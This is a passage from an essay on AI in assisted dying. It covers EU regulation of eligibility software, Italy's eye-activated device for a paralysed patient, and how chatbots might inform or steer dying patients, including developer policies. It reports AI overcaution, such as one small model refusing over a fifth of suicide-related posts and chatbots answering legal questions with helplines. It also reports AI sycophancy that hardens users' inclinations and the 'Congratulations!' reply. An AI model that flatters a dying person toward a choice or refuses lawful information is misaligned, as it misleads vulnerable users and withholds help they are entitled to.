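| Software that helps determine who qualifies | It controls access to an essential service, such as healthcare | 2 December 2027 |
| A machine that performs or monitors the act | It is a medical device, if the law treats it as one | 2 August 2028, if at all |
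| Software that helps review cases | It helps a judicial authority apply the law to facts | 2 December 2027 |

Two of these routes could be disputed. Dutch patients have no right to euthanasia, so a developer could argue that euthanasia is not an essential service to which anyone controls access. A review committee is not a court, although van Kolfschooten thinks software for its work would most likely count as judicial.

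The developer of a high-risk system must use good data, run a quality management system and register the product in a public database. A committee that used AI for review would also have to assess the risks to people's rights beforehand and describe its safeguards, such as human oversight and a way to complain. Van Kolfschooten adds that patients and doctors should be able to get an explanation of decisions that seriously affect them. This would help a patient whom a doctor had refused on a program's advice, but not one who had died after a doctor wrongly approved her.

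None of the EU AI Act's high-risk duties apply yet. Most of the Act took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed these duties. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* dates that law to 24 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

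If France opens its assisted dying procedure in January 2027 as promised, French doctors could use eligibility software for about eleven months before the legal duties for such software take effect. Until then, medical and criminal law would still bind the doctors, but nobody would have to show that the software was trained on suitable data.

### A device that only the patient could start

Dutch law lets a doctor end a patient's life but leaves it unclear whether a machine may do so. In Italy, by contrast, a doctor may help an eligible patient end her own life, but a doctor who performs the final act for her can face prosecution for killing a consenting person. A patient there who cannot move therefore needs a machine to carry out the final act.

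Libera, as the Italian press calls her, was a 55-year-old Tuscan woman with multiple sclerosis who was paralysed from the neck down. By September 2024 a medical commission had confirmed that she met all the conditions for assisted suicide, but the health authority could find no device on the market that she could operate with her voice, mouth or eyes. She asked a court in Florence to let her doctor administer the drug instead, and the court referred the criminal law to Italy's constitutional court for review.

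The Corte costituzionale's *Sentenza 132/2025* (2025) sets out the arguments. Libera's side said that two patients with the same illness, suffering and capacity had different rights only because one could still move a hand, and that the law abandoned people just as their illness became worst. They added that it might push others to die early, while they could still perform the act themselves. The government's lawyers replied that a patient loses control when someone else performs the act, and that this matters most if she has second thoughts at the last moment. Two other patients in a similar condition also opposed Libera. They wanted to keep sole control of both the choice and the act, and feared that an exception would weaken the law that protected their own lives.

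In July 2025 the court ruled the questions inadmissible without choosing between these positions. Its reason was that the Florence court had relied on a local purchasing body's search and had not asked national experts whether a device existed. But it added that Libera had a right to use one if somebody could find it within a reasonable time, given her suffering.

Private companies declined to build an eye-activated device for Libera's assisted suicide, so the Florence court turned to Italy's National Research Council (CNR). The Tribunale di Firenze's *Ordinanza del 17.03.2026 per chiusura procedimento e fornitura a Libera* (2026) describes software that requires a series of eye movements to confirm that the patient's gesture is deliberate and lets her stop before the final activation. A doctor of her choice assists. The order does not call the software AI, and the software does not judge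 her illness or her capacity. Libera died at home in March 2026. Maciocchi's *First assisted suicide with an eye-activated device made by the CNR* quotes a message in which she hoped that nobody else would have to wait two years.

On 4 December 2026, NoiTV's *Fine vita anche per le persone immobilizzate* (2026) reported that a laboratory had certified the device, that the health service could now use it without a judge's order, and that a patient in Campania had already used it. NoiTV's *Lojudice contro il macchinario per il suicidio assistito per gli immobilizzati* (2026) reported that the head of Tuscany's bishops expressed doubts about the device within hours.

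The case also exposed a gap in European safety law. The Italian health ministry advised that the device was not a medical device under EU rules because it was not meant for purposes such as diagnosing or treating an illness or compensating for a disability. The point about disability is debatable, since the device let a paralysed woman do what others do with their hands. But if the ministry is right, the medical-device route in the table does not apply to the final act. An AI system that ended a patient's life might then not have to meet the high-risk duties that apply to a program that forecasts how long she will live.

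The ministry recommended tests by an accredited laboratory. The government's lawyers told the Florence court that the recommendation was not binding, and the judge found that Libera could not reasonably wait for the tests. The National Research Council had already tried the device successfully in her home, so the decision was defensible for one patient. The later certification was the right step before anyone else used the device, and a country that wants such devices should require certification by law.

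If the device had mistaken a stray glance from Libera for a command, her death would not have been her own act. Van Kolfschooten warned in her essay on the Sarco capsule that responsibility for such a failure could fall somewhere between the manufacturer, the healthcare provider and even the patient. The council built Libera's device, the health authority supplied it, and the order left her doctor to judge whether it was safe for her. All three are named, but the order doesn't settle which of them would have been responsible if the device had started by mistake.

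The designer of such a device has to balance false starts against failures to start. If the device required four separate confirmations, and a stray glance had an independent one in ten chance of passing each, it would pass all four once in 10,000 times. But a tired patient who managed each confirmation 95% of the time would complete all four on only 81% of her attempts. She can try again after a failure but cannot undo a false start, so the designer should accept a good many failures.

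No number of confirmations can show that her request is voluntary, though, because a woman whose son has pressured her into agreeing can still move her eyes deliberately. The software establishes that she made the gesture, but people have to find out why she made it.

### What a machine could take off the doctor

Jones writes that no country lets an autonomous AI system perform assisted dying. Apart from access, the main argument for changing this is the strain on the people who perform it now. Van Kolfschooten cites a 2016 survey of 3,000 Dutch doctors, who commonly reported that preparing and performing euthanasia was an emotional burden, partly because they worried about doing it correctly. In interviews the same year, 17 Dutch psychiatrists were particularly reluctant, and increasingly so.

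A machine could relieve some of this. A reliable device would help a doctor who lies awake over a possible technical mistake, or a psychiatrist who has not done any physical medicine for twenty years. But in the interviews, psychiatrists gave many different reasons for supporting or refusing requests. A psychiatrist who isn't sure that a young patient is beyond help would be just as unsure if a robot performed the act.

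Some people think doctors should keep the burden. Jones warns that relying heavily on autonomous machines could weaken the attentiveness and empathy that good doctors need, and could distance them from the gravity of what they are doing. This is plausible, but nobody should ask doctors to suffer for the sake of seriousness alone. The burden protects patients only if it makes doctors more careful, and it may equally make a doctor delay until an eligible patient loses capacity. There is no evidence yet on which effect is larger.

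Software that monitors the patient is easier to defend, because it leaves the act with the doctor. A monitor might have helped in the three Dutch cases where a first attempt failed and the doctor did not properly check that the patient was still unconscious. It would probably not have been enough for the doctor who knew the rule but feared that a new attempt would fail too, and who needed an experienced colleague to call. Monitoring could also do harm if the doctor watched the screen and missed changes in the patient's face.

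### The person in the room

A doctor or nurse who is present can do things that are hard to build into a device. She can ask why the patient has gone quiet, send the family out for a few minutes, or come back the next day. She can also respond if something goes wrong that nobody planned for. Falconer's fourth decision, the check at the moment of assistance, was there for this reason.

A doctor's presence can also make it harder for a patient to back out. A woman who has second thoughts may find it awkward to tell a doctor who has cancelled a morning's appointments and driven forty miles. She might find it easier not to look at a screen. The doctor can make this less awkward by telling her beforehand that many people change their minds and that nobody will mind if she does, and a device that does nothing unless she acts gives her another way to stop.

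The person present does not have to perform the act. Libera's doctor was there to help her while she carried it out herself. A health service could relieve its staff of the final act, at least for patients who can work a device, and still have someone at the bedside. This would not remove the whole burden on staff, because watching is also hard.

Jones would still want a person there even if a machine could notice doubt and handle complications better than any nurse. He holds that machines cannot bear moral responsibility, and that a humane death includes symbolic rituals and gestures that give comfort and a sense of an ending. He also fears that health services would offer the automated version mostly to disabled, old or poor people, because it would cost less than looking after them. In the Lords, as Parallel Parliament records, Lord McCrea compared the future he feared to an automated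 phone line: "if you want death, just press a button".

Libera's supporters could reply that she had spent two years asking to be able to press the button. On their view, a death is humane if it is the patient's own, and the presence of a professional she did not ask for does not make it more humane. The two patients who opposed her in court cared just as much about acting for themselves, but they disagreed with her about whether a doctor may step in when a patient cannot act.

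Most of this conflict disappears once the law treats judging the request, performing the act and being present as separate jobs. People can judge the request, the patient can perform the act with whatever device she needs, and a professional can attend. Jones's fear about cost is then a reason to fund the professional's visit as part of the service, so that no clinic can save money by skipping it.

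A patient may want nobody with her when she takes the lethal substance. A law that put her own act above everything else would allow this, and most people who die under Oregon's law have no health worker present. But she may have complications, and any of the substance left in the house can kill someone else, as happened in Queensland. A professional could wait in the next room, help if she calls, and go in afterwards.

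## Whether talking to an AI system informs people or steers them

In September 2026 Andrew Hastie, a member of the Australian parliament, told an inquiry into AI about a terminally ill constituent's exchange with a chatbot. According to The Queenslander's *‘Congratulations!’ AI tells user mulling assisted death* (2026), the constituent told the chatbot they were considering voluntary assisted dying, and it answered "Congratulations!", "great to hear from you" and "that is wonderful news!"

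*Andrew Hastie Says Microsoft Copilot Suggested "congratulations!"* (Hunt, 2026) gives a different account, in which a terminally ill man wrote to Hastie that he planned to have an assisted death, and Microsoft's Copilot suggested the three phrases to Hastie as replies. Hunt's site is the weaker source, but this version makes more sense, because email programs suggest replies like "great to hear from you". If Hunt is right, the software was helping a politician answer his mail and did not advise a patient.

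Either way, this is a second-hand report of one exchange, so it cannot show how often AI systems make such mistakes. Hastie used it to argue that Australians should run their own AI, though an Australian model could make the same mistake. The mistake is also easy to recognise, whereas a patient would find it much harder to notice that a kind, fluent and accurate conversation had left her more inclined to die, or less.

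### What a good conversation covers

A good counsellor discusses the patient's illness and its likely course, the remaining treatments, palliative care and the freedom to withdraw the request, much as the new French law requires of the doctor who receives it. The counsellor also asks about the patient's doubts and finds out whether anyone is pressuring her.

Someone also needs to ask why she wants to die, because the answer changes what she needs to hear. Wilson Jones complains that British MPs removed from the English bill a requirement to ask this. If she is afraid of suffocating, somebody should explain how a palliative team treats breathlessness. If she is afraid that care fees will use up the money she meant to leave to her children, a social worker may be more use than a doctor. And if she has thought for thirty years that she would not want to live once she could no longer feed herself,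 she may already know everything she needs to.

Wilson Jones writes that all her patients who at first wanted to die stopped wanting to hasten death with the right support. She does not claim that the wish always passes, and her patients are probably not typical of people who apply for assisted dying elsewhere, because they came to a psychiatrist in a country where it is a crime. But a counsellor who treats the first statement of a wish to die as final will sometimes be wrong.

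A conversation informs a patient if it leaves her better able to choose by her own values. It steers her if it moves her towards one choice by other means, such as leaving out an option, dwelling on one fear or praising the decision she seems to be making. True statements can also steer. Suppose a woman with motor neurone disease asks two chatbots what to expect. One starts with how the disease ends and then explains the law on assisted dying. The other starts with what a hospice can do and mentions the law in its last paragraph. Both answers could be entirely accurate, but she might make different plans after reading one than after reading the other.

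### Who may mention it first

Some laws aim to prevent steering by restricting who may raise the subject. Victoria's original law, South Australia's and New Zealand's forbid health professionals from raising assisted dying with a patient who has not asked about it. The reason, which some members of Ontario's committee also gave, is that a doctor's suggestion can influence the patient. This restriction disadvantages patients who have never heard of the option or who only hint at it. Victoria has since decided to let doctors raise the subject, as part of a set of amendments that will also widen eligibility and shorten the waiting period, as The Catholic Herald's *Victoria reports death after partner took unused assisted dying drugs* (2026) notes.

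Western Australia and Queensland allow a doctor to mention assisted dying first, but only if she explains the available treatments and palliative care in the same conversation. The English bill would have left this decision to the doctor's judgment. Canada's association of assessors and providers advises that clinicians have a professional duty to raise the subject with patients who might qualify.

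These rules apply to clinicians, so none of them binds a chatbot. A developer could still copy one, and each would have odd results.

South Australia bans doctors from bringing up assisted dying with their patients. If a man in Adelaide asked a chatbot what his options were after chemotherapy had failed, and the chatbot followed the ban, it would leave out a lawful option from a list he would probably take to be complete. If it ignored the ban, it would tell him about something his own doctor is not allowed to raise. Following the ban would also require the software to recognise when someone is asking about assisted dying, which people often do indirectly. "Is there anything that would make it quicker?" might be such a question, but it might equally come from someone who is frightened of a slow death and wants reassurance.

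The Canadian duty is the least suited to a chatbot, because it depends on a clinician having examined the patient. A man who writes that back pain has ruined his life might qualify under Canada's second track, or he might have had a bad week. It would be reckless for a chatbot to suggest assisted dying to him based on one message.

The rule in Queensland and Western Australia is the best of these for a chatbot to follow if the person has asked about end-of-life choices and lives where assisted dying is lawful. A chatbot can easily include palliative care in every such answer. But an answer can comply with the rule and still steer the person, for instance by giving palliative care one dull sentence.

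Every Australian state and territory has now legislated for voluntary assisted dying, most recently the Northern Territory (InSight+, *The Northern Territory has just voted to legalise voluntary assisted dying*, 2026). But it is a federal crime to use a phone or internet service to counsel or incite suicide, and in 2023 the Federal Court held, in *Carr v Attorney-General*, that voluntary assisted dying counts as suicide for this purpose. Doctors have therefore avoided discussing parts of the process by video. The states and territories are still pressing for a change, according to *'An issue of equity'*, by the campaign group Go Gentle Australia. A chatbot can't meet people in person instead, as a doctor can. General information about the law is probably safe, because the offence depends on intention, but a long conversation about whether a particular person should apply is closer to what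 the doctors are avoiding.

### How far a conversation can move someone

Much of the evidence on persuasion by AI comes from politics. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *Science* on experiments in which nearly 77,000 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. A conversation with GPT-4o changed people's opinions about 40% more than a short written message from the same model. Over a third of the effect remained a month later. The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

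These results come from models that were told to persuade, so they don't show what happens when a patient asks an ordinary chatbot for information. People also lose little by changing their minds about public policy, whereas a patient deciding about her own death has strong reasons to resist a bad argument. But she may be exhausted, frightened and undecided, and she may talk to the chatbot every night for months rather than once for ten minutes.

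AI systems are more likely to steer people by agreeing with them than by deliberately persuading them. Cheng and colleagues tested eleven models in 2025 for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The models endorsed what users had done 50% more often than human respondents did. In two experiments with 1,604 people, those who received flattering answers about a personal conflict became more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers as better and trusted the model more.

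A sycophantic chatbot would encourage whichever view of assisted dying a patient already leaned towards. A tester who only counted how often the chatbot favoured assisted dying would find it neutral on average, although it had hardened every user's first inclination. A better test would be to describe the same patient twice, changing only which way she leans, and check whether the chatbot questions both inclinations equally hard. If she wants to die, the chatbot should ask what she has not yet tried, and if she refuses to consider assisted dying, it should ask whether she is holding on for her own sake or her family's.

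### Why the order of the options matters

Studies of framing, or how the presentation of a choice affects the decision, give another reason for concern. In a 1982 experiment, McNeil and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiotherapy for lung cancer. 18% chose radiotherapy when the researchers gave the results as chances of survival, and 44% did when they gave the same results as chances of dying.

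In a later trial, published in 2013, Halpern and colleagues gave 132 patients with incurable lung disease one of three versions of an advance directive. One version had comfort care already ticked, one had prolonging life already ticked, and the third had neither. Patients could change the ticked answer. In the end, 77% of the first group chose comfort care, compared with 43% of the second and 61% of the third. When the researchers later explained what they had done, hardly anyone wanted to change the form.

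Many patients may have followed the ticked box because they had no settled preference, or because they took it as a recommendation from people who knew more than they did. In either case, a chatbot's answer could have the same influence, because it has to put something first. A developer cannot remove that influence by deciding to be neutral.

The chatbot could reduce this influence by asking the patient what she wants to know about first, and by giving any important figure both ways: the number of people in a hundred who are alive after six months and the number who have died. If she seems to be settling on a choice, it could ask her to put the best reason against that choice in her own words. None of these experiments measured whether anyone became more or less willing to seek an assisted death, so the size of the effect on that decision is a guess. The worry is still reasonable, because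 Halpern's patients were making a choice about their own last months and a pre-ticked box changed what many of them chose.

### Biased answers about palliative care

A safeguard that relies on explaining palliative care works only if the explanation is good. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, Akhras, Antaki and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o for bias in July 2024. They wrote 100 questions with a prejudice built in, such as why all Black patients want to go to hospital when they die, to see whether the model would challenge it. They also wrote 84 pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's age, ethnicity or diagnosis. Three palliative care doctors rated the answers.

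The doctors found bias 33% of the time for the loaded questions and 26% for the pairs. The most common fault with the loaded questions was accepting the false premise. With the pairs, it was the risk that a patient would go without care because of who she was or what illness she had.

Those percentages have several limits. The researchers designed the questions to provoke bias, so the rates do not apply to ordinary conversations. The three doctors also often disagreed. At least one saw bias in 57% of the pairs, but a majority saw it in only 15%. The study tested a single model that newer ones have far surpassed, so it does not show how biased current models are. Akhras and colleagues published their questions, so any developer could run them on its current model and have doctors rate the answers.

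The type of error matters more here than the error rate. Some of the pairs compared cancer with heart failure, liver failure, kidney disease or dementia. Suppose an 84-year-old woman with heart failure writes that hospices are for cancer patients and asks about assisted dying instead. If the chatbot answers her question well but doesn't correct her belief about hospices, she will get accurate information about assisted dying while still believing that she has no alternative. She would not notice the error, because she already held the false belief.

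### A suicidal crisis or a question about the law

A chatbot that receives a message about wanting to die may be responding to someone in immediate danger or to someone asking about a lawful procedure. People disagree about whether suicide and assisted dying are different. The American Association of Suicidology stated in 2017 that suicide is not the same as a doctor's aid in dying, but it withdrew the statement in 2023. Many opponents of assisted dying think that every request for it deserves the response a suicidal person would get, while many supporters find it insulting to offer a crisis line to a dying man who has asked about his legal rights.

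A chatbot can recognize a practical difference without settling that dispute. A suicidal person may die within hours, while someone considering assisted dying is asking about a process that involves doctors and usually takes days or weeks. But the signs that normally distinguish them are unreliable in people who are terminally ill.

Depression is the obvious sign to look for. Wilson Jones cites the study of 92 terminally ill cancer patients in which 47% of those with major depression had a strong desire for an earlier death, compared with 12% of the others. Only about 15 of the patients had major depression, so these percentages represent roughly seven depressed patients and nine others. A chatbot that assumed depression behind every such wish would have been wrong about more than half of these people, but if it had never asked about depression, it would have missed the other seven. The numbers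 are small, and wanting death to come sooner is not the same as asking for help to die.

Other warning signs are nearly universal among the dying. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) used seven established risk factors, including stressful life events and hopelessness, which they describe as a lasting expectation that one's problems or future cannot improve. A woman with pancreatic cancer has had a very stressful event, and she may be right that her future cannot improve.

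A diagnosis also doesn't settle how a chatbot should respond. In the Netherlands, a young man with severe depression can lawfully ask a doctor for euthanasia, and he might also be at immediate risk of suicide. A chatbot he talks to needs to be able to respond to both facts.

### How chatbots respond to signs of suicide risk

Judd and colleagues had 43 American therapists and trainees play fictional clients who disclosed one risk factor after another to OLMo-2-32b, an open model. The therapists then marked whether each reply named the risk, showed concern, encouraged the person to seek support, gave a specific place to turn, and invited the person to go on talking. Across the 829 replies, the model became less likely to invite more conversation as risk factors accumulated, which is the opposite of recommended clinical practice.

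A dying patient could run into this problem without being in any danger. An honest conversation about assisted dying will bring up loss, fear and hopelessness one after another, so a model that behaved like this one would withdraw just as she got to her reasons. But the experiment covered only one model from 2025 and no real patients.

*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, October 2026) reached a related result in a broader test of eight models on more than 3,000 social media posts about suicide and self-harm. Most of the models rarely refused to engage, but one small model refused for more than a fifth of the posts. On posts from a forum for suicidal people, between 18% and 64% of replies contained at least one risky feature, depending on the model, and inattention to what the person had written was a major cause. The models included the recent Gemini 3.8 Flash and several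 small or older systems. Another AI model scored the replies, so its mistakes also affect these rates.

The researchers also looked inside some of the models and found that refusals of suicidal posts appeared to use the same internal signal as refusals of harmful requests. Suppressing that signal in two models made them refuse less, but in several cases their replies became riskier. Telling a model that a post expressed suicidal thoughts did not reliably help either. Instructions on how to respond, written with clinicians, both reduced refusals and made the replies safer.

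The instructions distinguish three levels of concern. In a crisis, the model puts the person's immediate safety first and directs her to emergency help and someone she trusts. At the middle level, it acknowledges what she has said and asks directly whether she is safe. At the lowest, it listens and responds without treating the conversation as an emergency. Goel and colleagues developed these levels for disclosures of suicidal thoughts, so the instructions may need changes for a patient asking about assisted dying. They still suggest that developers can improve a model's replies without limiting it to refusing or simply going along.

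### What each mistake costs

If a chatbot mistakes a suicidal crisis for a legal question, someone who could have survived the night may die. The harm would come from a calm, procedural answer that treated their death as a reasonable next step, and from the missed chance to keep them talking. The explanation of the law would probably not cause the death, since it consists of eligibility rules and appointments and gives them no means of killing themselves.

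If a chatbot treats a legal question as a crisis, the patient gets a helpline number instead of an answer. She may conclude that the subject is shameful and stop asking. She may also lose weeks when she has little time left, or turn to a less responsible website. This mistake is less serious in any one case, but a cautious chatbot could make it with almost every dying person who asked.

A developer who had to accept one of these mistakes should prefer the second, at least when a message expresses only a wish to die, because most people who send a chatbot such a message are not terminally ill. But developers seldom have to choose, because a chatbot can ask another question, whereas a doctor assessing eligibility eventually has to say yes or no. Asking about suicide also appears to be safe. Judd and colleagues cite research in which it did not cause suicidal thoughts and may have reduced them.

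### One message with several meanings

Suppose a chatbot receives this message late at night: "They've given me four months. I'm tired and I'm done. What do I have to do to end this?"

The writer may be asking how to apply for an assisted death, or he may be planning to kill himself tonight. He may want to stop chemotherapy, which he could do almost anywhere without any special procedure, or he may be worn out by pain and want help with it. The four months and the word "done" fit all of these possibilities, so a chatbot that started with a helpline or the text of the law would be guessing what he meant.

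The first reply should therefore be short. In it, the AI system could acknowledge how hard this sounds and ask plainly whether he is thinking of killing himself now, or is asking about assisted dying or about stopping treatment. If the answer is still unclear, a few more questions would help, asked one at a time so that he doesn't feel he is filling in a form.

| Question | Suggests a question about a lawful option | Suggests a crisis |
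|---|---|---|
| When does he imagine this happening, and who would be there? | In some weeks, with a doctor and perhaps his family | Tonight, alone, before anyone can stop him |
| What made him write today? | A scan result, or a view he has held for years | A quarrel, a sleepless night or sudden severe pain |
| What does he want to know? | Who qualifies, whom to ask, how long it takes | How to do it himself |
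| Who knows how he feels? | His wife or his doctor, or he wants help telling them | Nobody, and he is hiding it |
| What would have to change for him to want the four months? | Does not separate the two | Does not separate the two |

Of the four questions that help distinguish a crisis from a legal inquiry, the one about timing is the most useful, because a lawful procedure takes time and involves other people. The one about who knows is the least reliable, since a man may keep quiet because his family is devout or his doctor disapproves. The last question doesn't help with that distinction, but it may help him more than the others. If he says that he could bear it if he slept, a palliative nurse may be able to treat his sleeplessness this week.

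His answers may also show that he wants an assisted death but, having learned how long it takes, is thinking of killing himself tonight instead. His safety then comes first. The chatbot should urge him to contact emergency help and someone who can be with him, and keep talking with him. It should also tell him that his question about assisted dying is fair and that they can return to it, because if he believes he was denied an answer for admitting to suicidal thoughts, he will be less honest next time.

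If he refuses to explain and writes "just tell me", the chatbot can still give him a general outline of the legal route to assisted dying where he lives, along with a crisis line and another invitation to talk. The outline would cover whom to see and what they will ask, and would contain nothing he could use to harm himself that night. The chatbot should withhold information about methods, however it interprets his message.

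A conversation like this is not a formal assessment of capacity, and a chatbot should not tell him that he would pass one. The questions only help it avoid giving the wrong kind of reply.

### The case for AI counselling

Many patients have no wise, unhurried doctor to talk to, though opponents of AI counselling often compare it with such a talk. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Care of Terminally Ill Patients* (Gonçalves, Gaudencio and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates that the European Union was short of about 1.2 million health professionals in 2022, and that only 12% of the people worldwide who need palliative care receive it. A chatbot can spend two hours explaining to a patient what a palliative team does, go through it again the next day when she has forgotten half of it, and help her write down what to ask for, though it cannot wash her or adjust her medication.

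In a speech to Australia's National Press Club, the campaigner Andrew Denton (2026) said that up to 40% of Australians who apply for assisted dying do not complete the application, many of them because they started too late. Earlier information could help those people. Denton also said that about a third of those who complete the application never go through with an assisted death, and that for most of them, knowing they have the choice is enough. He has spent a decade promoting these laws, and other explanations are possible, such as patients losing capacity. But if he is even partly right, a clear answer about the law may make some people less desperate.

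Doctors also steer patients. Denton described Margaret Radmore, a nurse with terminal bowel cancer whose GP assured her that "we do really good palliative care". Radmore had watched people die badly for forty years and was not convinced. The GP may have been right about the care without answering her question. A patient with less experience might have dropped the subject. A chatbot, which would not have to see that patient at her next appointment, could at least have told her that there was more to ask.

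Some patients will also find it easier to tell a machine that they are ashamed of needing help in the bathroom, or that their daughter keeps talking about the house. According to Judd and colleagues, people who use chatbots for mental health support often give privacy and freedom from stigma as their reasons, but Judd and colleagues call this privacy an illusion. A company may store the conversation, and a relative who picks up the patient's phone may read it. A patient should know this before she writes about her daughter. If she says she is being pressured, the chatbot should encourage her to tell a doctor or social worker in private, because it cannot visit her or speak to the daughter.

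The case for using chatbots to inform people is stronger when those people need the information in another language. A chatbot can explain the basic rules on assisted dying in Vietnamese to a woman in Melbourne before her appointment, so that she does not first hear of them through a relative. A mistranslation could still mislead her, but at this stage she has time to discover the error, and no one will act on what the chatbot has told her.

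Patients whose doctors will not discuss assisted dying have the strongest claim to information from an AI system. Denton counted the Catholic Church, one of Australia's largest health providers, among the opponents of these laws. Doctors are entitled to refuse on grounds of conscience, but a dying patient on a ward where nobody will discuss the subject cannot easily find another doctor. She may not know that Australian states run navigator services, whose staff explain the process and help people find a willing doctor. The most useful thing a chatbot tells her could well be the service's phone number.

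## How general-purpose models should treat a lawful practice on which people disagree

A doctor can decide how to answer each patient, but the company behind a chatbot has to decide in advance how its model will answer everyone, including a dying woman in Oregon who wants to use her state's law and a man in England whose wife could face prosecution for helping him die. Laws on who may bring up assisted dying bind only clinicians, so for now the company is largely free to decide for itself.

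### Four policies

The most cautious developer would train its model to decline requests for help with assisted dying, such as how to apply, and to name a doctor or an official service that might help. A company has good reason to consider this policy, because its model cannot examine anyone and the staff of an Australian navigator service know the local procedure better than a model trained last year. But a patient may take the refusal as a judgment on her, and she may have turned to the chatbot because the people it names won't discuss the subject. Goel and colleagues made a useful distinction when they measured how often models refuse to engage with suicidal posts. They counted a referral as a refusal only if it replaced an answer rather than followed one.

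A developer could instead aim for a model that explains the law, the alternatives and the main moral positions without favouring any of them. People on both sides of the dispute could use it, and the developer would not have to claim authority over a question that parliaments have debated for decades. The model would be less helpful to users who want something more specific. For example, a man with six weeks to live who asks which form he needs may not want a summary of the arguments against using it.

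Balance is also hard to achieve, even in naming the practice. In a 2013 Gallup poll, 70% of Americans said yes when asked whether doctors should be able to end an incurable patient's life painlessly at the patient's request, but 51% did when asked about doctors helping such a patient to commit suicide. No term is neutral to everyone, so a model would do best to use the name in the user's local law and mention once that others call it something else.

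Some developers would rather treat assisted dying like any other legal service and help with whatever is lawful where the user lives. This policy would be the most useful to eligible patients, and it would leave the moral question to legislators, whom voters can remove, rather than to a company. But the model's behaviour would then depend on facts it can't check, and a lawful choice can still be bad for the person making it.

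The boldest option is to let the model state a moral view. A user who asks "do you think I should do this?" may want an honest answer rather than a survey of opinions. Training may also have given the model a leaning, which the user would be better off knowing about. People who think assisted dying is a grave wrong may see a balanced account of it as complicity, and so may people who think it cruel to refuse a dying patient. But unlike a friend, a popular model would give the same opinion to millions of people, some of them exhausted and undecided, and conversations with AI can change people's minds.

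Somebody would also have to choose the model's view of assisted dying. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) starts from the principle that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. The company surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave and changed some of its rules where respondents disagreed with them. A survey like this could show which view of assisted dying is most popular, but people who hold a different view would have no reason to accept the popular one as their chatbot's answer. Sibarium (2026) makes a similar complaint about Anthropic, the company behind the model Claude, in *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*, which profiles the ethicists who shape Claude's moral outlook.

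A developer can mix these policies. For example, a model might explain the moral arguments impartially, help with paperwork where that is lawful, and refuse to say what it would do in the patient's place. The large companies' published rules all suggest a mixture like this, though they don't settle how to combine the policies.

### OpenAI's rules

The Model Spec is OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The current version dates from 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't address, so the company has organized the document around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

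OpenAI has leaned towards even-handedness on contested questions for some time. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced a version from February 2025, said that models should help users make their own best decisions and not steer them with an agenda. The new version explains more fully what that means when a user may be making a mistake. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may raise consequences the user has overlooked and help her reflect, but it may not treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

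This rule is sensible for assisted dying. Under it, a model could ask a patient whether she would feel the same if her breathlessness improved, but could not refuse to explain the law on the grounds that she would probably change her mind.

The rule on self-harm is much firmer. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) states that the model "must not encourage or enable self-harm". This is a root-level rule, so neither users nor the businesses that build on the model can override it. It also requires the model to respond supportively and try to keep the person safe when the context strongly suggests a risk to life, even if the person has not mentioned suicide. Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

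The answer then depends on whether a lawful assisted death counts as self-harm, which the rule leaves open. If it does, the model must not help a dying woman in Oregon with her application, even though state law allows it. If it doesn't, refusing her would conflict with the same document's aim of maximizing users' autonomy as far as is safe. The document also says the model should default to inaction when two root-level rules conflict. That is a good default for an AI agent about to delete files, but inaction can harm a patient with only weeks to live.

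A second conflict is over whether the model should ask about a user's intentions. The 2025 version tells it never to do so in order to decide whether to refuse. OpenAI had reasons for this rule, since such questions treat ordinary people as suspects and anyone with bad intentions can lie. But when a message could be either a suicidal crisis or a legal inquiry, asking is the best way to find out which. The model can ask without breaking the rule if its purpose is to choose the right kind of help. In practice, though, the answer also affects what the model refuses, because a man who says he intends to die tonight will not get help with a form. According to Mowshowitz, the new version is more permissive about questions and tells the model to seek clarification when it needs to.

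OpenAI treats local law mainly as a limit. Under the 2025 version of its rules, the company could override most of them for a particular country only to comply with the law. It also committed to being open about significant changes it made because of local laws, especially those that might affect fundamental rights. So if a country banned chatbots from discussing assisted dying, OpenAI should at least tell users there that the law had changed the answer. Mowshowitz reports that the new version puts more weight on keeping models from "violating applicable laws". It can be hard to tell which laws are applicable. If a man in London asks an American company's model about a Swiss organisation, at least three countries' laws might apply.

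Newsroom America reports that OpenAI now wants its models to follow relevant social and professional norms. The rules for doctors in South Australia and Canada contradict each other on whether to raise assisted dying with a patient, so a model that followed the medical profession's norms would first have to choose which jurisdiction's rules to use.

Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new version is that many of its examples have obvious answers, so they teach the model little about hard cases. A worked example about assisted dying would avoid this problem.

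### Anthropic's and Google's rules

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgment and less on ranked rules. Sibarium describes it as 84 pages meant to give Claude an "ethical character". Anthropic calls it the final authority on the company's vision for Claude.

*Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution* quotes the constitution's aim that people "across the political spectrum" should rightly see Claude as fair and trustworthy. Under that January 2026 text, Claude, like professionals who serve a divided public, should give balanced information on contested questions and generally keep its own opinions on them to itself. On assisted dying, this amounts to the even-handed policy.

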